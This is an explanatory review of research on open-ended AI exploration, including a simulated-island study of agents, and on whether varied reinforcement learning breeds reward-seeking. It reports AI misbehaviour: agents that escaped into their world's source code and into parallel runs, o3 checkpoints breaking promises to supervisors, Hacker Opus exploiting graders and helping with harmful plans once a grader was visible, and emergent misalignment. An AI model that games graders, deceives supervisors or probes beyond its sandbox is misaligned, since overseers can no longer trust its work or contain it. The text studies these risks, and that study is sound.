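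Other tests of AI research give mixed results. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, without internet access. Some did far better than others, but the company judged that none had found a fundamentally new method and that the winning techniques all resembled published ones. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents worked on two unpublished research questions, and the people who had originally studied those questions rejected both resulting papers. But Anthropic reports that its agents' best method for correcting faults such as deception outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. A method can outperform human ideas without containing anything new, so this result is clearer evidence that low expectations of AI are wrong than that AI is original.

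Mathematics provides much stronger evidence of novelty. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts…* (October 2026). OpenAI withdrew three preprints the next day because of a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt.

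An earlier release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, had presented new results on ten problems, each with a proof that a computer could check. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, noted that OpenAI did not report how many other problems its model had tried and failed to solve. For the later release, the October figures show results on about 9% of the problems attempted. Despite the poor scores in Epoch AI's own test, its *About FrontierMath* calls earlier results, such as one on the unit distance problem, an "existence proof" that AI can contribute significantly to research mathematics.

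The two October results are compatible. An agent with a 9% chance of solving any one problem will usually fail if it is given only one, but it will solve hundreds if it is given 4,000. Epoch AI set a single, difficult target, since most human attempts at a new training method don't end in a publishable success either. A mathematical proof is also easy to check and either works or doesn't, whereas testing a training method requires slow experiments with noisy results.

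The mathematics therefore refutes the strong claim that models can only repeat what people have already found, but not the narrower claim that reinforcement learning mainly sharpens what pretraining supplied. The manuscripts cannot show how often the model would have found the same proofs without reinforcement learning. Nor do they show that rich environments helped. Better pretraining, practice with a proof checker or more computing time per problem could each have produced the same theorems, and a problem stated in a single prompt gives an agent no rivals and little to explore. To find out what a rich environment adds, researchers would need to train copies of one model in varied and plain settings with the same amount of computing, then give each copy the same unsolved problems and number of attempts.

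## A test of discovery: thirteen agents left on an island without a task

*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, October 2026) comes close to part of that comparison. The researchers left thirteen copies of a language-model agent on a simulated island for 30 hours without a task. They then gave them four tasks on the island and compared the agents with identical ones that had never been there.

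### Thirty hours on the island

Each agent was Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 running in the coding tool Claude Code, with a simulated body and a folder of files. According to the project's web page, also called *Is this Machine Playing?*, the island measures 110 metres. It has platforms of different heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, and its highest point is the Spire, a narrow column 20 metres tall. The agents received a text list of every object's position, size, shape and colour, but no images. They had six commands: move, stop, jump, pick up, place and throw.

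One file described the agent as "naturally curious", easily bored and fond of exploring, but the agent had no instructions about what to explore. Whenever an agent stopped, an automatic message asked it to keep doing whatever it wanted. Every hour, the program returned the objects to their starting places and cleared the agent's working context. The team added these resets because agents that ran for several hours without one became less active and often got stuck in idle loops.

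Each agent's files survived every reset, including a diary of events and a file of knowledge and techniques. The model's parameters never changed, so an agent could carry something from one hour to the next only by writing it down.

The agents stacked towers, drew shapes with cubes and set up simple versions of bowling and basketball. Eight of the thirteen reached the top of the Spire, the first in hour 2 and the last in hour 30. Agent 9 had recorded as a fact that the rock could not be placed. When it tried again at a greater height, the rock stayed in place, and the agent used it as a step to the Spire. Agent 12 never stepped onto a platform and spent most of its time drawing figures on the ground, such as a butterfly and a sailboat. Agent 9 laid out a different pattern in each of its last fifteen or so hours, a routine that falls short of the unending novelty that the definition of open-endedness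 requires.

### A planted secret and an unknown one

Cloos and colleagues programmed in one technique for the agents to find and left it out of the instructions. If the rock hits something hard enough, up to eight new cubes appear. Almost all thirteen agents discovered this, which shows that they could explore, but the designers learned nothing new about the island.

The designers did not know about the second technique. An agent that throws a block while rising in a jump can send it far higher than it could from the ground. The island's program sets the velocity of a thrown object as

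v(object) = s × d + 6 × u + 0.35 × v(body)

Here s is the speed the agent asks for, up to 10 metres per second, d is the direction of the throw, and u points straight up. The last term adds 35% of the agent's own velocity. A full-speed upward throw from a standing position launches the block at 10 + 6 = 16 metres per second. If the agent is rising at 10 metres per second, the block leaves at 19.5 metres per second. It then rises about 49% further above the point of release, because the height gained grows with the square of the launch speed. If the agent is falling at 10 metres per second, the block leaves at 12.5 and gains about 39% less height.

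The extra height matters because a standing throw peaked at 19.55 metres in one agent's measurements, just short of the top of the Spire.

The team had not asked for the last term of the formula. Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, added it when writing the program from the team's general description of the island. The team could have learned about the technique by reading their own code, which makes their surprise less impressive. But designers who let AI write their environments will often overlook details like this, and the agents had no access to the code.

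The idea behind the technique is also very old. A ball thrown from a moving cart keeps the cart's velocity, and Claude Opus 4.7's training data certainly included this. The agents discovered that the island partly followed this principle, a fact its designers didn't know. Their reliance on a known principle fits the sceptical view that models mostly draw on what they have already learned, but the fact about the island was new.

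### How one agent tested the idea

In its sixth hour, agent 1 jumped, waited 0.20 seconds and threw a block straight up at full speed. It had predicted a peak of about 26 metres, but the block reached 32.24. The agent noted the difference. To check one possible cause, it jumped while holding the block and measured how high both went. The test corrected a height the agent had misremembered but did not explain the extra six metres.

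The agent then proposed that the block had picked up some of the agent's upward velocity. A simpler explanation was that the block had started from higher up. To tell these apart, the agent predicted that a block thrown during a fall would peak lower than one thrown from standing, which could happen if the block inherited the agent's downward velocity. If only the starting height mattered, the block should peak higher, because a falling agent is still above the ground. The agent waited 0.35 seconds after jumping, until it was on the way down, and threw again. The block reached 16.27 metres, below the standing throw's 19.55.

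In the next hour, the agent varied the delay. Its successful throws ranged from 43.95 metres after 0.10 seconds to 24.39 after 0.25, so it recorded that a shorter delay was better. It called 0.10 seconds optimal, although it had not tried anything shorter. It never measured the 35% either. When it later threw from a raised platform, it predicted a peak of around 54 metres and got 62.03.

This was a good experiment because the agent made a prediction that could have failed and that did not follow from the rival explanation. Cloos and colleagues say they chose this case as an illustration, so it shows what an agent can do rather than what agents usually do. The agents also made weak inferences. One concluded that the ring flew further than other objects because of its aerodynamic shape, but the simulation has no air.

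Six of the thirteen agents proposed that velocity carries over and ran a test that ruled out the simpler explanation. The first did so in hour 5 and the last in hour 23. One agent suggested the idea in hour 6, dropped it, and confirmed it in hour 23. None of the 13 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5 or the 13 running Claude Haiku 4.5 made the discovery, but those runs lasted only ten hours, and only three of the thirteen Opus agents had made it by then.

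### Experienced agents against fresh ones

In the comparison, each agent had a stated goal and one hour in a new copy of the island. The fresh agents had the same model, tools and instructions, but their two memory files contained only advice on how to use them.

| Goal | 13 fresh agents | 13 agents with 30 hours' experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 2 built more than two; the most was 6 | 8 built more than two; the most was 16 |
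| Put as many objects as possible on the Spire | 3.5 on average | 10.3 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing a platform | More than half failed | 3 failed |
| Build the tallest single tower | Similar scores | Similar scores, but two agents managed only 4 blocks |

The twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers, so an agent that built three or more must have made cubes with the rock. If experience made no difference, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen about 4% of the time. The Spire throw result is less certain if judged by failures alone. If seven fresh agents failed, a gap at least that large would happen by chance about 23% of the time.

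A fresh agent could also make discoveries within its hour. One finished two towers, declared that this was the maximum possible with twelve blocks, and went exploring. It fetched the rock, noticed that a new cube had appeared, and worked out how to make more. It ended up with at least five towers. The agent found this technique when it thought it had already met its goal, which supports the idea that undirected exploration can find what a task-focused agent would miss, though this is only one run.

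The experiment shows only that 30 hours on the island was better than none. The experienced agents already knew the basics, such as how close they had to stand to pick something up, while the fresh agents had to spend part of their hour learning them. To show that agents learn more from free exploration than from assigned work, the team would have needed a third group that spent 30 hours practising set tasks.

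Nathan Cloos, who led the project, makes a bolder comparison in ČT24's *AI krabi prozkoumávali svůj virtuální svět. Chovali se jako zvídavé děti*, a Czech television report on the crab-shaped agents. He says they learn orders of magnitude more efficiently than agents trained by reinforcement learning, needing 30 hours of experience instead of thousands of years. But like the hide-and-seek players in *AgentGarten*, these agents started with a model that already contained a great deal of knowledge about blocks, jumping and throwing.

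### Deleting one technique from memory

A difference between two groups doesn't show which part of the experience helped. To find out, Cloos and colleagues copied three agents and erased every mention of one belief from each copy's memory files. They then ran each original and its copy five times on each of the four goals.

Without its note on the mid-jump throw, Agent 1 took 19 minutes to land a block on the Spire, up from 60 seconds. It still succeeded well within the hour, presumably because it worked out the technique or a substitute again, so the note mainly saved time. The agent also put more objects on the Spire than before. Cloos and colleagues think it went back to carrying objects up and placing them, which is slower but more reliable. The discovery had therefore made the agent worse at one of the four goals, because the agent used the throw where an ordinary method worked better.

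Agent 2 lost the rock technique. The number of towers it built fell from six to two on average, and its scores on the other three goals did not change.

This is the strongest evidence in the study because it links a particular piece of text to a particular ability. A written technique is easier to transfer to a new task than the hide-and-seek agents' entangled skills. But the island agents also had an easier test, which used the same world and the same objects.

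However, each edited agent represents only one history, and the team chose which three to edit. Five runs on each side is also a very small sample. The study reports changes in four of twelve comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce fewer than one on average, so luck is unlikely to explain all four, but any one of them could be a fluke.

### Errors that last

Agent 7 knew how to make cubes with the rock but was among the weakest tower builders of the experienced group. Its notes contained the false belief that placing blocks was unreliable and that it should build towers by throwing them. When the team erased the belief, the agent's towers became significantly taller.

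Agent 12 wrote in its notes, as a "verified" claim, that jumping lifted the body by about two centimetres and was useless for climbing. It later added advice not to waste time trying. Agent 1 found that a jump raised the body by more than six metres. Agent 12 never climbed a platform in its 30 hours or in the tests that followed.

The instructions in the memory file were to separate what had been verified from what was only suspected, and to correct disproved beliefs at once. Agents sometimes did this very well. Agent 10 recorded that it had juggled two blocks, then noticed that its program had counted 50 cycles in 2.4 seconds, although a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to rise and fall. It worked out that it had been grabbing the blocks again just after letting go, so it withdrew the claim and then juggled them properly.

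These cases suggest that a false note is harder to correct when it leads an agent to stop trying. Agent 12 gave up on something it believed it could not do, so it never saw evidence against that belief. Agent 9's false note about the rock was similar, and the agent corrected it only because it happened to try again. Agent 10, by contrast, kept trying something it wrongly believed it could do, and eventually got a result that made no sense.

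Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn2Play Bench*, found the same problem in a different setting. They wrote 20 text games with hidden and often absurd rules so that agents could not rely on what they already knew. In one game, set in an office, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion. In another, about combining ingredients to make gems, an agent saw one combination fail and wrote a rule against many others, including one that would have worked.

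Keeping the full record of earlier games is one possible remedy, because it lets an agent recheck the evidence behind a conclusion. With the model Kimi K3, agents that kept full records improved by 16.9 points between their early and late games, while agents using four methods that condensed experience into lessons, rules or workflows improved by 1.8 to 14.8. With Claude Opus 5 the advantage disappeared, and two of the four methods did slightly better than full records. The island agents began each hour with all their conclusions but only a one-line summary of each event in the diary, so they may have found it easier to trust a conclusion than to check it.

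### How much came from the prompt

The curiosity file is an obvious reason to doubt that the agents were playing, which is the question in the study's title. It is not surprising that an agent explores if its designer has told it that it loves exploring. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), an earlier study of agents without tasks, has the same problem to a greater degree, since its prompt described the agent as designed for continuous exploration and told it to choose what to explore.

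Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without the curiosity file and with a system prompt that gave little more than the locations of their folder and the island. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities, which is good evidence that the agents didn't need a curious persona to keep busy. But the memory files still included instructions to record techniques, label hypotheses and note what would confirm or refute each one. Agent 1's careful experiment may be partly due to those instructions. The four-goal comparison also used only agents that had the curiosity file, so it doesn't show whether agents without it learned as much.

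Behavior differed more between models. Five agents running GPT-5.5 in Codex and five running Kimi K2.6 in its own coding tool did far fewer kinds of things than the Claude agents. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower, and these agents spent more of their time resting or tidying their files. Since the coding tool changed along with the model, either could be responsible. Li and colleagues found that changing the software around a model can substantially change how well it learns.

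Their games also suggest that models from more than one company can learn hidden rules. The average best score was 80.1 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 76.2 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with a top human score of 84.3. These agents had a goal, though, and some stopped looking for better strategies once they found one that partly worked. An agent's ability to learn may not predict its willingness to explore without a goal.

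Much of the evidence about play comes from language models that read the agents' transcripts and notes. A judge model identified 682 episodes of play, an average of 38 for each Claude Opus 4.7 agent, 22 for each Kimi agent and 15 for each GPT-5.5 agent. In several of these analyses the judge was itself a Claude model, which might be more likely to label text as play when the style is familiar. According to *AI agents were left alone without any tasks*, a Ukrainian news report from UNN, the cognitive scientist Eunice Yiu is impressed by the study but thinks it does not establish that the models were really playing.

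The case for discovery doesn't depend on the answer to this question. Tower counts, throwing times and block heights come from the simulator, and thrown blocks do inherit velocity in the program's code. The more serious limit is that the study took place on one small island, with a handful of objects well suited to stacking and throwing. The 35% rule holds there but may not hold anywhere else. An agent might write equally useful notes about a laboratory or a company's software, but this study did not test that.

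### Why the agents needed a sandbox

Cloos and colleagues warn that an agent that sets its own goals may be less inclined to follow instructions, which could weaken human oversight. They want developers to work on play alongside safety methods, with extra monitoring and containment while agents explore. They write that a car on a public road or a robot in a factory should not improvise. Cloos told ČT24 that today's agents can explore when people let them and still follow instructions exactly, but that using their discoveries safely will require new infrastructure to monitor and control them.

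In early runs, before the team confined each agent to its own files and blocked its network access to everything except the island, some agents read the source code that defined their world. Others found parallel runs of the experiment and began to interact with them. Some inferred from the names and arrangement of nearby folders that they were the subjects of an experiment, and wrote notes about what it might be testing. The designers had meant the island to be the environment, but an agent with a command line could explore the rest of the computer too.

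## Whether varied training favours the task or the score

Some agents on the island guessed that they were in an experiment, but this didn't help them because nobody was scoring them. In reinforcement learning, a grader (a program, model or person) always scores the agent's work. An agent that can work out what its grader checks may be able to raise its reward in almost any environment. Varied training removes tricks that work in only one setting, which supports the hopeful view. But it should also strengthen habits that raise reward in every setting, and attention to the grader may be one of them.

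### Tricks that fail somewhere and habits that pay everywhere

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known agent rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin around would prevent this, just as varying the hurdles made accidental solutions less likely in Heess and colleagues' obstacle courses.

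It is hard to predict which cue an agent will settle on. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested agents from over 100 training sequences in more than 250 unfamiliar environments and identified salient features as a driver of their behaviour. For a coding agent, the tests that decide its reward are a salient feature of nearly every task.

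Suppose an agent trains in 100 coding environments and solves half the tasks in each. Memorising every answer in one environment would raise its overall success rate by half a percentage point. Working out what the tests check might raise its success rate from 50% to 55% in every environment, ten times the gain. If the designer then adds another 100 environments, the gain from memorising those answers falls to a quarter of a point, while the gain from working out what the tests check stays at five points.

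Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account of the work, gives an example. A user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data next to the request described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should please the grader and answered 4.

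Reward-seeking is defined by an agent's reasoning, unlike specification gaming, which is defined by the result. An agent that learns to skip difficult tests by reflex, without thinking about a grader, is gaming the specification but not seeking reward. A reward-seeker can behave well when the grader is accurate, because scoring well then requires doing the task. Training then cannot distinguish it from an agent that cares only about the task. Højmark and colleagues conclude that more varied training environments are not enough to remove reward-seeking.

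For the reasons above, variety might fail to remove reward-seeking, but it will promote reward-seeking only if attending to the grader earns more reward than just working on the task. Højmark and colleagues cite a finding by Anthropic that suggests it sometimes does. Researchers could distinguish Claude Fable 5's internal representations of easily exploited environments from those of environments that were harder to exploit, and the distinction grew during training. When they suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its training reward fell. Suppressing that representation could have damaged other abilities too, so the drop does not prove that the model was earning reward by thinking about the grader.

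### A toy model of the competition

*The behavioral selection model*, a framework from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, treats training as a kind of natural selection among patterns of thought. In this model, a pattern spreads to the extent that it causes behaviour that training reinforces, and its starting frequency also affects the outcome. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, expresses this idea in equations.

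The post sorts an agent's attempts into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that do not. The expected reward in one environment is then

R = p × S + (1 − p) × L

Here p is the share of attempts that involve reasoning about reward. S is the average reward of those attempts, and L is the average reward of the others. The post calls L the "local skill" because it comes from habits that suit one environment and may be useless elsewhere. The difference S − L is the skill gap, which is positive when attempts that involve reasoning about reward get more reward on average than the others.

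Training can raise R by making reward-seeking more common or by improving either skill. The toy model keeps p, S and L between 0 and 1 by tracking each on a log-odds scale, where p becomes ln(p/(1 − p)). If training follows the slope of the formula, it pushes the three quantities with these strengths:

- **Share of reward-seeking:** a × p(1 − p) × (S − L)
- **Reward-seeking skill:** b × p × S(1 − S)
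- **Local skill:** c × (1 − p) × L(1 − L)

The learnability constants a, b and c set how quickly each quantity responds to training. Both skills improve in proportion to how often the agent uses them, so the agent improves slowly at a way of thinking it rarely uses.

An agent might reason about reward in 1 attempt in 1,000, succeeding 90% of the time when it does and 50% otherwise. With every learnability set to 1, the push on reward-seeking is about 0.0004 and the push on local skill is about 0.25, which is 625 times as strong. The agent gets better at the task long before it reasons about reward often, and as L catches up with S, reward-seeking loses its advantage. In a single environment, reward-seeking can still win if local skill improves slowly. It can even win without an initial skill gap if the reward-seeking skill improves fast enough.

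More environments change this because habits of thought, as well as skills, can transfer between them, and the toy model simply adds up these effects. If each other environment contributes a fraction t of the push that an environment gives itself, then N similar environments push with a total strength of

1 + (N − 1) × t

When t is one tenth, 100 environments exert 10.9 times as much training pressure as one. The table applies this to the same agent, assuming that reward-seeking transfers at this rate and local skill doesn't transfer at all.

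| Environments | Initial push on reward-seeking | Initial push on local skill | Local push divided by reward-seeking push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.25 | 625 |
| 100 | 0.0044 | 0.25 | 57 |
| 1,000 | 0.040 | 0.25 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.6 |

Reward-seeking can start with the weaker push, as long as it becomes common before local skill catches up. *Physics of RL* calls the smallest number of environments at which this happens the critical diversity. For the agent in the table, it is roughly 6,000 environments if S stays at 90% while reward-seeking is rare. An agent that initially reasons about reward in 1 attempt in 100 would need only about 600. The post's plots show a similar pattern, in which critical diversity plotted against starting frequency is nearly a straight line on logarithmic axes.

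The starting frequency matters so much because how strongly training reinforces a pattern depends on how common the pattern already is. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls the same tendency "rich-get-richer" dynamics. A designer might therefore do more to prevent reward-seeking by making it rarer before reinforcement learning begins than by changing the number of environments.

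Some real environments are more alike than others. *Physics of RL* also reports simulations with up to 10,000 environments scattered through an abstract space, where transfer weakened with distance. Reward-seeking still increased with the number of environments, as long as it gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as local skills.

### Assumptions and objections

*Physics of RL* describes several of its own assumptions as unrealistic. It assumes that an attempt either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't, that the agent can eventually reach a perfect score either way, and that the agent trains on every environment at the same time. It also assumes that getting better at the task doesn't improve the attempts that involve reasoning about reward. In a more realistic version, skill at the task would help those attempts too, and the post expects this to make reward-seeking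 easier to reach.

One commenter objected that the model leaves out the effort of thinking and learning. Thinking about the grader takes time, which may not be worthwhile if the agent needs the local skill anyway. But one general skill may be much easier to learn than thousands of separate ones, in which case reward-seeking could become dominant however rare it was at the start. Another commenter pointed out that motives specific to one environment might make the best strategy easier to notice and learn.

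The most serious objection to drawing conclusions about reward-seeking in particular is that many other skills also work across environments. Arithmetic does, as one commenter observed, and so do planning and careful checking. The equations would be the same if p were the share of attempts in which the agent double-checked its work. They show why varied training favours general patterns, but which pattern it favours most depends on the skill gaps, learnabilities and transfer rates, and *Physics of RL* assumes these instead of measuring them. Varied training could favour a good habit for the same reason, as designers who train for good traits hope.

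Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is only one of a family of motives that training would favour equally, so there is no special reason to expect it to emerge over the others. An agent might instead care about being selected by training, and seek reward only as a means to that. The article also notes that designers can make good motives fit training better, for instance through inoculation prompting, in which they tell a model during training that an exploit is acceptable so that using it does not conflict with good behaviour.

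A commenter and the post's author also discussed whether reward-seeking is bad at all. The commenter imagined a health agent rewarded for its user's heart rate, sleep and steps. It might seize control of its reward signal, force the user to exercise forever or give sensible encouragement. The post's author replied that the model does not distinguish good outcomes from bad ones, and that even sensible encouragement could come from a reward-seeker. The danger is what such an agent does when the grader is flawed or absent.

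### Measuring what spreads during training

Biologists have a general way to account for the spread of a trait. The Price equation splits the change in a population's average trait z into two parts:

change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

Here w is fitness, w̄ is its average, and Δz is the change in the trait between parent and offspring. The covariance term measures selection, since it is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The other term measures transmission, or how the trait changes as parents pass it on.

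Suppose that 10% of an agent's attempts involve reasoning about the grader, and that these earn an average reward of 0.6 while the rest earn 0.5. If each round of training makes attempts more common in proportion to their reward, the share that involve this reasoning rises to 11.8% after one round and passes half after 13. This happens even if the reasoning does nothing to raise the reward and just tends to appear in attempts that succeed for other reasons.

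*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation to this kind of spread. In one experiment, a model trained for 20 steps on school mathematics problems while a separate tool split the activity in one of the model's layers into many features. The researchers froze the part of the network that produced those features, so that only selection among the model's answers could change how often each feature appeared. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether it became more or less common, although the size and course of the change varied. In biology, the Price equation is true of any population by definition, so a good fit by itself reveals little about causes. The link between an early correlation and a later change is more useful, because a designer could measure the correlation before the trait spreads.

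*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, developed it with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. A trait can be any recurring feature of a model's behaviour or reasoning. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make each trait more or less common, so researchers can test arguments they could previously make only in words. The team verified it across several training pipelines and models of different sizes. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

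The condition about computing power matters because, with a fixed budget, adding environments leaves less practice in each. In the toy model, spreading one environment's worth of training across 100 would leave each local skill with 1% of its former push and a general pattern with one-tenth transfer with 10.9%. Both would develop more slowly, but the general pattern's push would still increase relative to each local skill's by the same factor of 10.9.

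### Whose preferences a model follows

To measure reward-seeking, researchers need a task where the grader rewards something different from what the people behind the task want. The prompt could state what the grader rewards, but a capable model may recognise the conflict as a test. GPT-5.5 did so when Højmark and colleagues tried this, and it wrote code in the style the user preferred. So before testing, they changed what the models believed.

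For each belief, they generated about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, and trained the model further on them. The beliefs mostly concerned trivial points of programming style, such as whether text in a program should have single or double quotation marks. One copy of a model learned that its grader preferred double marks and its users single ones. Another copy learned the reverse. The measure is

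grader gap = (rate of double marks when the grader prefers them) − (rate of double marks when the grader prefers single ones)

If the copies used double marks in 80% and 30% of their programs, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A gap of zero would mean that the beliefs made no difference overall. The opposing preference is essential, because a model that knows only what its grader likes might assume that its users like the same thing. Models made this assumption in early tests without the contrast, and the measurement failed.

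Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. They had trained each version to please one target: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target for all three on short programming tasks, but on the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The original model already leaned that way, which may partly explain this result. A change in the gap during training is therefore easier to interpret than its level at any one point.

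The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The team made 36 altered versions of each checkpoint, covering three points of style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew from earlier to later checkpoints. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the models were not just becoming more responsive to authority in general. The increase was clear on short programming tasks but smaller and less consistent on some longer ones.

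Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty instead of quotation marks. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. In each condition, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference to the grader.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
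|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had seen any documents, so believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task did not make it more dishonest. It became far more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though its developers supposedly wanted the task done. Its honesty therefore still depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. A similar gap appeared in a test where a model could escape trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator.

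Reading the models' reasoning would have led to a different conclusion, because on tests aimed at reward-seeking the two checkpoints mentioned graders at almost the same rate, in 30% to 32% of transcripts. A model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down, or mention a grader and then ignore it.

These results may have a narrower explanation than a general desire for reward. One commenter on *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* doubted that o3 would take over its own reward mechanism if it could. The commenter thought o3 had learned to want tasks solved in certain coding contexts, but also that further training in this direction could be unsafe for similar reasons. Højmark and colleagues likewise limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

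The o3 study compares earlier and later checkpoints from a single training run. Højmark and colleagues examined several other explanations for the trend, such as later checkpoints being better at absorbing the documents, and found none that accounted for it. But they did not train one copy on a narrow range of environments and another on a wide range. Later checkpoints may have been trained on more kinds of task as well as for longer, and comparing checkpoints cannot separate the two effects.

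The team also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flawed graders. With one of the three points of style, the average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. This training evidently made both models more responsive to graders. Here too, the models being compared differed in what their training rewarded rather than in how varied it was.

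### A failed replication and three more weeks of training

The rise in reward-seeking may be specific to o3. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning. Vigji, who was taking a course in AI safety research, taught these checkpoints conflicting beliefs about graders and other authorities, as Højmark and colleagues had done, but did not replicate the effect.

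One failed replication does not overturn the o3 result, because the models and their training differ in many ways. A model might need to know more about its own training before it can act on beliefs about a grader, or Olmo's reinforcement learning may have been too short or too clean to reward such reasoning. But the failure is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks always has this effect. The code, training documents and test outputs are public, so other researchers can check the replication for flaws more easily than they can inspect o3.

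Olmo provides an unusually clean comparison of training lengths. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* covers two versions with the same starting model and the same data at every stage, but one had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. Its outputs mentioned that it might be in a test roughly twice as often. Such remarks were very rare during the model's original training on text, at around 1%. They became much more common during training on worked examples, almost disappeared during training on preferences between answers, and increased again during reinforcement learning.

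A model can be aware of a test without wanting to please its grader. Olmo's makers also added no new environments in those three weeks, so variety cannot explain the increase in test awareness. If longer training alone can cause such an increase, researchers who add environments by extending the training would wrongly attribute its effect to variety.

### Cheating that stayed in graded tasks

A reward-seeker should behave differently when it sees no grader. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic tested something close to this by training a version of Claude, which they called Hacker Opus, on the worst environments they could find. According to Astral Codex Ten, a blog that covers AI research, many such environments contain malformed or impossible tasks, so a model gets more reward by cheating than by honest work.

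Hacker Opus exploited graders in dozens of recorded cases, but it behaved no worse than the ordinary model on tests unrelated to hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet when someone tried to persuade it. But the researchers could get it to do these things when they added a statement that its work would be graded and made a grader clearly visible.

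The result is good news for ordinary use, since a habit learned from broken environments did not spread to every conversation. It also fits the reward-seeking account closely, because the presence of a grader determined whether the model misbehaved. In the toy model's terms, transfer was high between graded tasks and close to zero elsewhere. This boundary may not prevent misbehaviour when the model works as an agent, because agents often have tests to pass or a score to reach. An agent could also mistake a real situation for a graded one.

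Other experiments have found wider effects. In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it became malicious in general, recommending violence and naming Hitler as its favourite historical figure. Astral Codex Ten suggests that Hacker Opus may have avoided this because it could treat cheating as part of passing its training, and so had no reason to see itself as a villain. Similarly, Evans and colleagues had found that the model did not become malicious in general when the user explained that the insecure code was for a cybersecurity class.

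The pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist offers a different explanation, based partly on everyday use of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable. Both models have a record of cheating on benchmarks, but in ordinary work Nostalgebraist has seen only lesser faults, such as overconfidence and sensational writing. The theory is that quick reflexes carry over from graded tasks to other work, while long plans to reach a goal do not. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, instead emphasises the kind of grader. A model can hack an automatic test, but it can only flatter or mislead a grader that applies loose criteria, and it may correctly see human users as more like that second kind of grader.

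None of these explanations guarantees that cheating won't lead to broader misalignment. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that open models, including a version of Olmo with 7 billion parameters, sometimes became more broadly misaligned after learning to exploit graders. This varied from run to run and was more common in a condition where the model reasoned about its exploits. Training on flawed tasks can teach cheating, but it is still uncertain which conditions keep the cheating from spreading.

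### Separating variety from everything else

The experiments with o3, Olmo and Hacker Opus measured cheating or attention to graders, but didn't test the effect of varied training. Heess and colleagues, and later Bai and colleagues, compared narrower with more varied training and found that variety often helped agents in unfamiliar settings. However, they measured success, which a reward-seeker and an agent devoted to the task could achieve equally well. So there is direct evidence that variety removes fragile tricks, while the claim that it promotes reward-seeking rests mainly on theory.

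*Physics of RL* proposes a way to test the theory on small language models. Researchers would build environments where reasoning about reward gives a known advantage, and first train a model to reason that way often enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen the habit. They would then train copies on single environments and on larger sets, and measure how well each skill transfers. If the theory is right, reward-seeking should become dominant from a lower starting frequency in the copies trained on larger sets. The total amount of training would have to be the same for every copy, since three more weeks of training changed Olmo.

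Such an experiment should also vary the quality of the graders. If 1,000 environments all reward passing a visible set of tests, an agent can learn one habit that raises its score in all of them. But if the graders are accurate and check the work in different ways, studying the grader may bring no more reward than doing the task, and the skill gap that the toy model depends on would be close to zero.

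## What happens when many agents share a rich setting for days

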